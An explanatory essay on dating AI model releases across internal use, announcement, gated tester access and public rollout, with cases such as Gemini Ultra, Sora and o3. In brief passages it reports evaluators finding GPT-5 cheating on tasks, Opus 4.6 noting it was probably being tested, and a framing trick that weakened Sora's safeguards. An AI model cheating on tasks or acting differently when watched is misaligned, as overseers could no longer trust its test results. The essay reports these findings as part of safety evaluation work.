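# When is an AI model released? Dating models that are announced, previewed and rolled out in stages

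## What stages lie between a company's own use of a model and public access?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude is a large file of numbers, which a company produces by training on text and other data. The file has to be run before anyone can use the model, and the company decides who gets access. Its own staff nearly always come first. Outsiders usually follow in groups over weeks or months, though some models are never opened to them. People use "release" to mean the day of the blog post, the day the first partner logged in, or the day anyone with a credit card could sign up. Anyone who wants to know how long a model stayed private has to choose one of these dates.

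### From the first usable version to the finished product

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at different points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for one of its models calls them "snapshots". (A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.) At first, only the people training the model can use a checkpoint. The company records it in its own logs, and the public normally doesn't know about it.

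Internal use, formally called internal deployment, starts when staff can use some version of the model for ordinary work, such as writing code or running experiments. The first such day is the *internal use date*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes this stage as lasting weeks or months for the most advanced models. The definition of internal deployment is not quite settled. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so the stage ends when the first outsider gets access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed as long as the company uses it for sensitive tasks like AI research or generating training data, even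 if the public has it too.

Even the start of a company's own use can be hard to date. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a chart of Anthropic's internal models. Brinton points out in *If it's not safe for the public* that the chart places each model at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them." A small team may have had the model for some time before that date.

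Internal use leaves very little public record, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on it. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither text specifies what the public should see. Invited evaluators can't always pass on what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders therefore tend to work out the dates afterwards, and only tentatively. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), for example, says only that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have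 been in internal use before their release. Exact dates are rare, but Anthropic gave one for Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026, which was six weeks before the company announced the model.

Outside testers usually get access next. They are specialists whom the developer asks to attack or measure the model, including government institutes and nonprofits like METR. The public tends to learn of their work only later, from the system card or a tester's own report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed, which vary widely. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures deserve some caution. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 four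 weeks before release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Testers may also get a different checkpoint from the one released to the public, as METR did during its seven days with GPT-4.5.

The *announcement date* is the day the developer first publicly names the model or shows its results, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. An announcement gives no one new access, but it leaves the clearest record of any stage, a dated public post, which is probably one reason people so easily mistake it for the release. The two often fall on the same day. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to developing models in secret and announcing them only on release, because the public is then exposed to risks it doesn't know about.

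*Gated access* is access only for outsiders whom the developer or a government has individually approved, such as trusted testers, partners and pilot customers. Testers already have it before an announcement. Afterward, companies using the model for their own business tend to join them, and the public knows that outsiders have access. The record consists of a press release, perhaps with a list of partners, and whatever the partners choose to say. It seldom shows when each partner got access.

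Anyone can apply to join a waitlist, but the company decides whom to admit and when, so two people who sign up on the same afternoon may get access weeks apart. An outsider can date the sign-up page but not most of the admissions.

*Open access* begins when any member of the public in at least one country can use the model, paid or free, without individual approval. Many companies widen access gradually in a *staged rollout*, starting with one subscription tier, country or product, or with a share of accounts. From this stage on, there are many dated records, including price lists, release notes and users' posts.

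The last stage, *general availability*, is a label developers give to a product they regard as finished and will support. Open access often comes earlier, under a name like "beta" or "preview". People also use the phrase more loosely. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, saying that the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage "while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux most likely meant only that the public did not have it yet.

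Many models skip stages or go through them out of order. Testers had GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after its launch on 13 May. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the model itself later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms at the same time: Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Other models are only ever used inside the company.

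### What a lag measures

A *lag* is a subtraction:

lag = end date − start date

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before the public got access to the model on 7 August. The lag would presumably be longer if measured from the first day OpenAI's own staff could work with the model.

The measured gap between internal use and public access depends on the start date as well as the end date. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, gives about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The GPT-4 count starts at the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training, while the o1 count starts in November 2023, when a project called "Q*" already existed. The two figures aren't really comparable, because they start at different points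 and neither starts when internal use began.

A lag that has not ended yet is a *censored interval*. If staff began using a model on 1 September and the public still cannot use it on 5 December, we know only that its lag is at least 95 days. Leaving such models out of an average lag makes companies look quicker to release models than they are, because the omitted models include the slowest ones.

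The main reason to date these stages is to learn how far private capability runs ahead of what outsiders can see. If a company typically uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, the best model the public can try is about two months behind the company's best. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use is "upstream" of public release because companies use their strongest systems to build the next ones, so choices that no outsider can examine shape what is released later, and when. Buck guesses that a job inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate covers all kinds of private information, not just early access to new models, and people dispute how large the lead is.

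People also want to know how much notice the public gets, which differs slightly from the lag between internal use and open access. If staff start using a model on day 0, and the company announces it on day 40 and opens it to everyone on day 100, the lag is 100 days, but the public has only the last 60 to prepare. METR uses image generation to show why this matters. People who know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can distrust such pictures, while people who don't know may fall for them.

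Release dates may soon matter legally as well. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that companies wait until the public has had a model for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. Either rule would require someone to determine the day a model became public.

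### Solaiman's gradient

The idea that release comes in degrees goes back to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman looked at systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 and set out six levels of access, from closed to open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce the system | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
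| Gradual or staged | The system in steps, over a set period | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option to adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | BLOOM, GPT-J |

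In this scheme, developers decide separately whether to gate a system, or limit it to approved users, and they can gate hosted, API and downloadable systems. Gating lets a developer exclude risky uses and, if the system runs on its own servers, revoke access. However, approved users can still give others access by sharing a password or a screen, or by passing on the file.

The levels describe how open a system is, but not when it became so. Solaiman placed each system according to its original release method, which is why GPT-2 is listed under "staged" although anyone can download it today. To date a release, we need to know the day a system moved from one level to another, and a system can have several such days. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 has at least two, because it went from hosted use to an API after seven months. The second level, staged release, is harder to date because it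 takes place over a period rather than on a single day.

Later work has mostly refined the question of openness. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier definitions by whether they treat openness as a gradient, a score or a yes-or-no property, none of which gives a release date. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators decide who may use a system based on how powerful it is, regardless of the form in which the developer releases it.

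*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) draws a useful distinction for dating models between release, meaning that something is available, and access, meaning that people can in practice use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Meta therefore released the model to everyone on the day it was published, but relatively few people could run it on their own machines.

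### Why developers open models in stages

OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Solaiman describes the pauses between stages as time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms, and estimates that substantial research of that kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) reports that worry among staff at both companies.

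Computing capacity is also scarce, and outside users take up processors that the company could use for research. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected companies to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper models derived from them, partly because serving the largest models would be unprofitable and partly because rivals could train on the answers. A company that holds a model back also keeps the model's help with research to itself. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

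Opening a model first to the most expensive subscription brings in money while limiting the number of users. Solaiman and colleagues note that high costs can deter malicious users as well as honest ones.

The law also causes delays. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, longer than many of the testing periods miclchen lists. Patel includes legal work among the tasks involved in launching a model to outside users, along with building filters and user interfaces, securing cloud partners' systems and handling communications. A company that uses a model only internally can skip much of this.

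A company that wants attention can announce a model long before it is ready to offer it to users, but companies may also have reasons to stay quiet. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft, and Patel suspects that companies will grow wary of showing off stronger models if each one seems to threaten another group of jobs.

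## Is a model released when it is announced but nobody outside can use it?

Three well-known models became available to the public months after they were announced: 64 days later for Google's Gemini Ultra, 117 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 298 for OpenAI's video generator Sora. The companies kept changing all three models in the meantime, so the public got versions slightly different from those announced.

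### Gemini Ultra

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro; and Nano, which was small enough to run on a phone. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with a score of 90.0%. But the public couldn't use Ultra that day. Google was still running safety checks and training the model further on human feedback. It planned to give selected customers, partners and safety experts access first, then developers and businesses early in 2024.

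Pro was the model people could use on 6 December. Google's chatbot, Bard, switched to a version of Pro that day in more than 170 countries and territories, and developers got access a week later. Someone who read about Ultra's 90% score and opened Bard to try it was using a smaller model. The statement "Google released Gemini on 6 December 2023" is therefore true of Pro but not Ultra, and a dataset with a single row for "Gemini 1.0" can easily list Ultra's scores with Pro's release date.

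Until February, outsiders had to take Ultra's scores largely on trust. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, noted at the time that independent testers still needed to confirm them. Google's post compared Ultra with GPT-4, and Google used GPT-4's API to calculate scores that OpenAI had not reported. OpenAI could not test Ultra in the same way unless Google gave it access.

Google opened Ultra 1.0 to the public on 8 February 2024, 64 days after announcing it, through a subscription called Gemini Advanced. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) lists the price as $19.99 a month after a free two-month trial, with service in English in more than 150 countries and territories. Anyone in those places could subscribe without approval, so open access began that day.

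Hsiao adds that Google had "further refined the underlying model" before the launch. The post has no new benchmark scores, and its evidence of quality is a blind comparison in which outside raters preferred Gemini Advanced to the leading alternatives. The refinement need not have lowered any test score, but readers can't tell from the two posts whether the subscribers' model would also have scored 90.0% on MMLU.

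### Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. The announcement, OpenAI's *Sora*, included unedited clips made by the model. OpenAI gave access to red-teamers (specialists in making a model misbehave) and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. It did not present this as a release. OpenAI said it was showing its research early to get feedback from outsiders and to let people see what AI would soon be able to do. A spokesperson said the company had no plan to make Sora broadly available soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024).

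Sora then spent almost ten months in gated access. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 people in over 60 countries used it through the artists' programme and made over 500,000 requests. Not everyone with access used the same version. Early in the year, red-teamers tested a Sora model without the later product's safeguards. From September into December, another group tried the product itself while OpenAI changed its safeguards.

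In late November some of the artists complained that the programme was mostly public relations, and they put a tool online that let anyone use their access, Digital Trends reported. The tool opened access to the public about two weeks before OpenAI's own release date, but OpenAI had not agreed to this, so it is better recorded as a leak than as a release.

OpenAI opened Sora to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers on 9 December 2024, 298 days after first showing it. They got a new version, Sora Turbo, which OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes as significantly faster than the one from February. It made clips of up to 20 seconds, while the February announcement had promised up to a minute. OpenAI left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora* notes that high demand had also led OpenAI to close account creation by 10 December, and that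 it was open again by the 16th.

Subscribers in the EU, the UK and the other excluded countries got Sora on 28 February 2025, according to The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025). That was 81 days after the first group and 379 days after the announcement.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer things. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and the API was due to close on 24 September. The public could therefore use Sora on the web for 503 days, though by the end the name also covered a successor, Sora 2. Counting from Sora's original announcement instead gives 801 days, almost 60% more.

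### o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last of its twelve days of product news, and still lists the event as "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". The programmer Simon Willison, who was taking notes live, concluded from the broadcast's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that there would be no new model to try (Willison, 2024). OpenAI posted that day that the results came from "an early version" and that it planned deployment for early 2025, according to LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024).

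Safety researchers could apply for early access until 10 January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. OpenAI warned on the application form that o3 would not be available for several weeks, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* (2024), so even accepted applicants had to wait. On the day of the announcement, o3 was available only to OpenAI's staff and a few invited evaluators.

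The plan changed twice after that. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would make o3 part of GPT-5 instead of shipping it as a separate model, which left o3 with no planned release of its own for some weeks. Altman reversed the decision in April. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models are all about 'thinking with images'*, he wrote that combining everything smoothly had proved harder than expected.

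OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got access that day, as did developers, though some developers had to verify their organisations first. Enterprise and Edu customers got access a week later, and free users got only a smaller model, o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

On 2 February 2025, 44 days after announcing o3 and 73 days before releasing it, OpenAI launched deep research for Pro subscribers. This tool searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on "a version of the upcoming OpenAI o3 model" adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) calls the model an early version of o3. Members of the public were therefore paying to use some form of o3 before its release.

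These subscribers could not pick o3 for an ordinary conversation or connect their own software to it. 2 February is a reasonable date for when the public first benefited from o3's abilities, but people could not use o3 as a general model, or test it, until 16 April.

### The o3 of December and the o3 of April

Much of o3's fame came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second, based on OpenAI's later price for o3-pro. People solve the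 same puzzles for about $5 each.

On the day OpenAI released o3, the foundation added a notice to its December article to report that OpenAI had confirmed the released version was not the one the foundation had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days later, gives scores for the released version and lists what had changed. The foundation now calls the December model "o3-preview".

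| | o3-preview, December 2024 | o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Computing power per question | Up to a level that OpenAI does not offer in the product | Lower |
| Training on ARC puzzles | Yes, on 75% of the public training set | Not directly, though some indirect exposure is likely |
| Tuning | An early version, before the product | For chat and product use |
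| ARC-AGI-1, low setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, next setting reported | 88% | 53% |

The score drops 35 points between the last two rows, but the two results are not directly comparable because the settings differ. "Low" in December meant six attempts per puzzle, while "low" in April was one of three levels of reasoning effort that the released model offers. The training on ARC puzzles may also have helped the preview. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much difference it made.

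In April, the released o3 at its highest setting returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those answers right, which seems to close the gap, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be the easier ones. ARC Prize asks people not to report the 82% as a score.

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December OpenAI said o3 scored above 25%, when most rival models scored around 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* recounts that on 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported a score of about 10% for the released model.

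The test had also grown, from 180 problems in one version to 290 in a later one, as Epoch pointed out, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's own published results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The figure above 25% came from what the company's research chief, Mark Chen, had called "aggressive test-time compute settings", as Dataconomy (2025) reported. Some of the drop may therefore come from the settings and the test rather than the model. Another reason, according to OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, was that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use.

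A claim about when a capability became available should take its score and its date from the same model. The o3 that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, but the o3 it released on 16 April 2025 scored 41% or 53% at the settings that gave usable results. It is therefore wrong to say that the public got an AI that scores 76% on 16 April. It is also wrong to say that the o3 in ChatGPT already existed on 20 December, because OpenAI had not finished making that model.

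The evidence supports two records for o3. The model now called o3-preview had achieved its scores by 20 December 2024, but it never became available to the public in that form. The model called o3 became publicly available on 16 April 2025, with lower scores. A database with only one row for "o3" must either leave one of them out or mix up their data.

The 117 days, then, measure the time from the announcement of a model called o3 to the release of a product with that name. The public's wait for what o3-preview could do had not ended by 16 April 2025, because the released o3 had not matched the December scores. On that date, the wait was still a censored interval of at least 117 days.

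The announced and released versions of a model do not have to be identical, since companies adjust models right up to launch and often afterwards. A reasonable test is whether anyone has repeated the measurement on the public version. The size of the gap for o3 is known only because ARC Prize did this. If nobody has repeated the measurement, the score should be listed with the announcement date, and the release date should be listed without a score.

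### Results from models that were never products

Some published results come from systems that are not offered as products. In its Gemini announcement, Google estimated that AlphaCode 2, a competitive programming system it had built using a specialised version of Gemini, did better than 85% of human competitors. Pichai and Hassabis explained how people would get Ultra, Pro and Nano, but gave no such plan for AlphaCode 2.

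The best-known example is from 19 July 2025, when Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental research model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Wei added that the model was separate from the forthcoming GPT-5 and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

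Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. On 1 August it gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians, while subscribers to its most expensive plan got a faster version, which it rated at bronze-medal level. Dating the gold-medal version's release to 1 August would repeat the o3 mistake, because subscribers got a different version.

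A result like OpenAI's has no release date to look up. One can still ask when the public first had any model, from any developer, that did as well on a comparable test. That date is harder to find than a launch post. Until such a model is available, the interval between the result and public access is censored, meaning that only its minimum length is known.

Such announcements help date the start of the lag. A company must have a model before it can publish the model's results, so the capability existed inside the company no later than the day of the announcement. OpenAI had a working Sora by 15 February 2024 and a model with gold-medal results by 19 July 2025. The true starting dates are earlier, so a lag measured from the announcement is a minimum, and outsiders can rarely determine how much longer the true lag was.

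### Public use without an announcement

Models have also reached the public before anybody announced them. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes feed a ranking that companies care a lot about. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there without a developer's name. It was so good that people suspected it was an unannounced OpenAI model, and the site's operators took it down within days.

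Two related models, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", followed in early May. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, and William Fedus, then a researcher there, confirmed that "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" had been a version of it.

Anyone could use the site without approval, so the public was using a version of GPT-4o roughly a week before they could have known its name. Whether this was open access is debatable, because visitors could not choose which model they got in the site's blind contests. It seems more sensible to treat this as a public test. The same applies to "nano-banana", an image model that people used on the same site in August 2025, before Google revealed on the 26th that it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

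A third case qualifies as open access. In early April 2025, a free model named Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Users could choose it by name and build software on it. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, and Quasar Alpha turned out to have been an early version of it. The lag from announcement to open access is therefore about minus ten days, because access came first.

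The identity problem applies here too. Each anonymous model was a version of the later product, and a developer can test several candidates this way and launch only one. If an unnamed model impressed a visitor in April, that is good evidence that somebody had such a model then, but weaker evidence about what the company sold in May.

### Should an announcement count?

People can act on an announcement long before they can use the model. Anyone who saw Sora's clips in February 2024 had reason to be more suspicious of realistic video from then on, which is the sort of warning METR wants the public to get from early disclosure. On 20 December 2024, months before o3's release in April 2025, ARC Prize told its readers that they would have to update their intuitions about AI because of o3, and should plan for such abilities to compete with human work fairly soon. It also called for an open-source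 replication. The announcement is a sensible end date for a study of how long a company knew about a capability before the public did.

How much people learn from an announcement depends on whether they can believe it. ARC Prize ran its own tests of o3 on puzzles it keeps private, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI alone. Gemini Ultra's scores in December 2023 came from Google. Sora's clips fall in between, because viewers could judge their quality but could not see how many failures OpenAI had discarded.

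Announcement dates are also convenient because a blog post has one date for the whole world, whereas access reaches different subscriptions and countries at different times. But a model can be announced more than once. Google told the public in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, seven months before it named Ultra or published any scores, so "the day Google announced Gemini" could mean either date.

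The contents of a post can also change. When OpenAI announced its Astra model on 3 September 2026, a draft for journalists listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same foundation, but by the next day the live post listed 99.99%. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots and found that a comparison score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83%. OpenAI replied that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. Anyone who takes a score from an announcement should probably record the time as well as the date.

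The ordinary meaning of the word counts against all this. People who ask when a company released a model usually want to know when others could start using it, with whatever benefit or harm follows. People can also learn things from using a model that they can't learn from a demonstration. For example, OpenAI says red-teamers found during Sora's closed months that setting a request in a medical or science-fiction scene weakened the safeguards against sexual content, which the February clips couldn't have shown. OpenAI says it then added protections.

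An announcement is also a poor guide to whether a release will happen. If announcements counted as releases, o3 would count as released in December 2024, even though OpenAI decided in February 2025 not to release it. OpenAI's olympiad model would also count as released on the day it was announced, even though OpenAI said that day that the public would not get it.

The choice would matter even more if a rule depended on it, because a company can publish a blog post whenever it likes. If Patel's proposed 90-day wait began at the announcement, OpenAI could have used o3 to work on its successor from 20 March 2025, 27 days before it released o3 to anyone. For Sora, the wait would have ended in May 2024, almost seven months before the public could use the model.

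## Does access for trusted testers and business partners count as release?

Gated access often lets a few outsiders use a model that the public has never heard of. These outsiders are usually safety evaluators, companies that want to build products on the model, or early users the developer has chosen. Each group uses the model differently and leaves different evidence of when it had access.

### Who gets in, and what they may say

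Evaluators test a model and don't normally use it for work of their own. In some ways they see more than a paying customer does. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI shows ordinary users only summaries of that reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions for METR, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply the access and computing credit.

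Evaluators rarely publish anything before the developer does. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says its rule is to publish a measurement once the model is public and it can stand behind the result. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the GPT-5 report 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model.

METR seems to use "public" loosely in that rule. On 8 May 2026 it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but opened only to selected organisations. A model can therefore appear on METR's chart even if the public can't sign up for it.

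Commercial partners try a model in their own business and tell the developer how useful it is. Before launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave earlier versions to a small set of customers, who mostly tested their abilities and ease of use. The customers also reported some odd behaviour, such as the model unexpectedly switching languages.

Partners often keep quiet until the launch, so the public may learn of their access only through leaks. In September 2023, three months before Google announced Gemini's three sizes, a small group of companies was trying a stripped-down chat version. The Decoder's *Google begins external testing of its GPT-4 competitor "Gemini"* attributes this to three anonymous sources who had spoken to The Information. Google was still developing the largest version, Ultra, internally, so the leak, even if accurate, can't be used to date when anyone outside Google first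 had access to Ultra.

Hand-picked early users are the closest to ordinary customers because they use the model for their own purposes, but they sometimes get only part of a product. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes a programme in which Gemini app users apply to Google and a limited number get unreleased features. Someone in that programme might be testing a new button that runs on an old model, so "early access to Gemini" isn't necessarily early access to a new model.

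### How much time evaluators get

These testing periods can be judged against the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The table shows six cases in which a developer or tester disclosed when access or testing began. The dates for Opus 4.6, except the release date, come from Anthropic. The other dates come mainly from the system cards and METR reports that miclchen quotes. The last column counts weekdays from the first date up to the day before release.

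| Model | Tester | Access or testing began | Release | Days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 | 7 |
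| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 | 8 |

Only GPT-5 reaches 20 weekdays, and METR didn't spend all of them testing. It evaluated the model for three weeks and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August. Still, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

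The disclosed testing period is shorter for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, a span of six weekdays.

The testing of Opus 4.6 shows what testers can and can't do in a short time. The UK institute had three working days, which was enough to run its tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but the model refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models. The institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week. It put the model through hundreds of hacking challenges and found previously unknown flaws in real software.

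Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. The model's outputs very often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so Apollo didn't think its good behaviour was strong evidence. Designing better experiments would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published Apollo's statement that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

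METR's method shows why a few days may not be enough. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. It first sets up the software that lets the model use tools, tries this on a small set of tasks and fixes any faults. It then runs each task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take about a day, but crashes force restarts, and people have to check suspicious results for cheating. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. It added its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 15 days after the public got the model.

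Three days is very short even for testing a modest update, especially when one of the other testers said it needed far more time. A developer could reply that a modest update needs less testing than a new kind of model, which seems a fair argument for a shorter test. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, says that 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems", and Opus 4.6 came only ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

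Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK institute, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. It has not explained the decision, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

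This matters for dating as well as safety. Disclosures about outside testing are one of the few ways the public learns that a model existed before its release, so having fewer testers leaves fewer dates on which an unreleased model is known to have existed.

### What a tester's date proves

A tester's date gives a minimum in the same way as an announcement does. Some version of the model existed by the day the tester received it, and the company kept it from the public at least from then until the release:

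private interval ≥ release date − date of a tester's first checkpoint

For GPT-5, this gives a minimum of 28 days. When several testers disclose dates, the earliest date gives the best minimum. For Opus 4.6, the earliest is the date of Apollo's first checkpoint, which gives a minimum of 12 days.

The calculation requires a start date, but developers often disclose only a duration. The UK institute tested Opus 4.6 for "three working days", which could have started a week or a month before launch. Reported durations can also conflict. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. They may have counted from different events, but neither figure gives a start date.

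The minimum can also be far too low. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 117 days after announcing results from an early version. Counting back 15 days or three weeks from the release, based on the testers' figures, would suggest only that OpenAI had the model by late March, which misses about 14 weeks. A short testing period is therefore no evidence that a company released a model quickly, since the company may have called in testers late.

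The date a tester got access doesn't quite establish when internal use began either. In principle, a developer could send a checkpoint to METR before letting its own engineers write code with it. That seems unlikely, and Anthropic reports that its staff used several snapshots of Opus 4.6 throughout the late stages of training, and that more of them used the model over time. But Anthropic gives no starting date, so Apollo's 24 January remains the earliest firm date among these disclosures.

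As with o3, the version testers get may also differ from the public one. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for both the snapshot it had mainly tested and the final model, so it is reasonable to use the earlier date for its findings.

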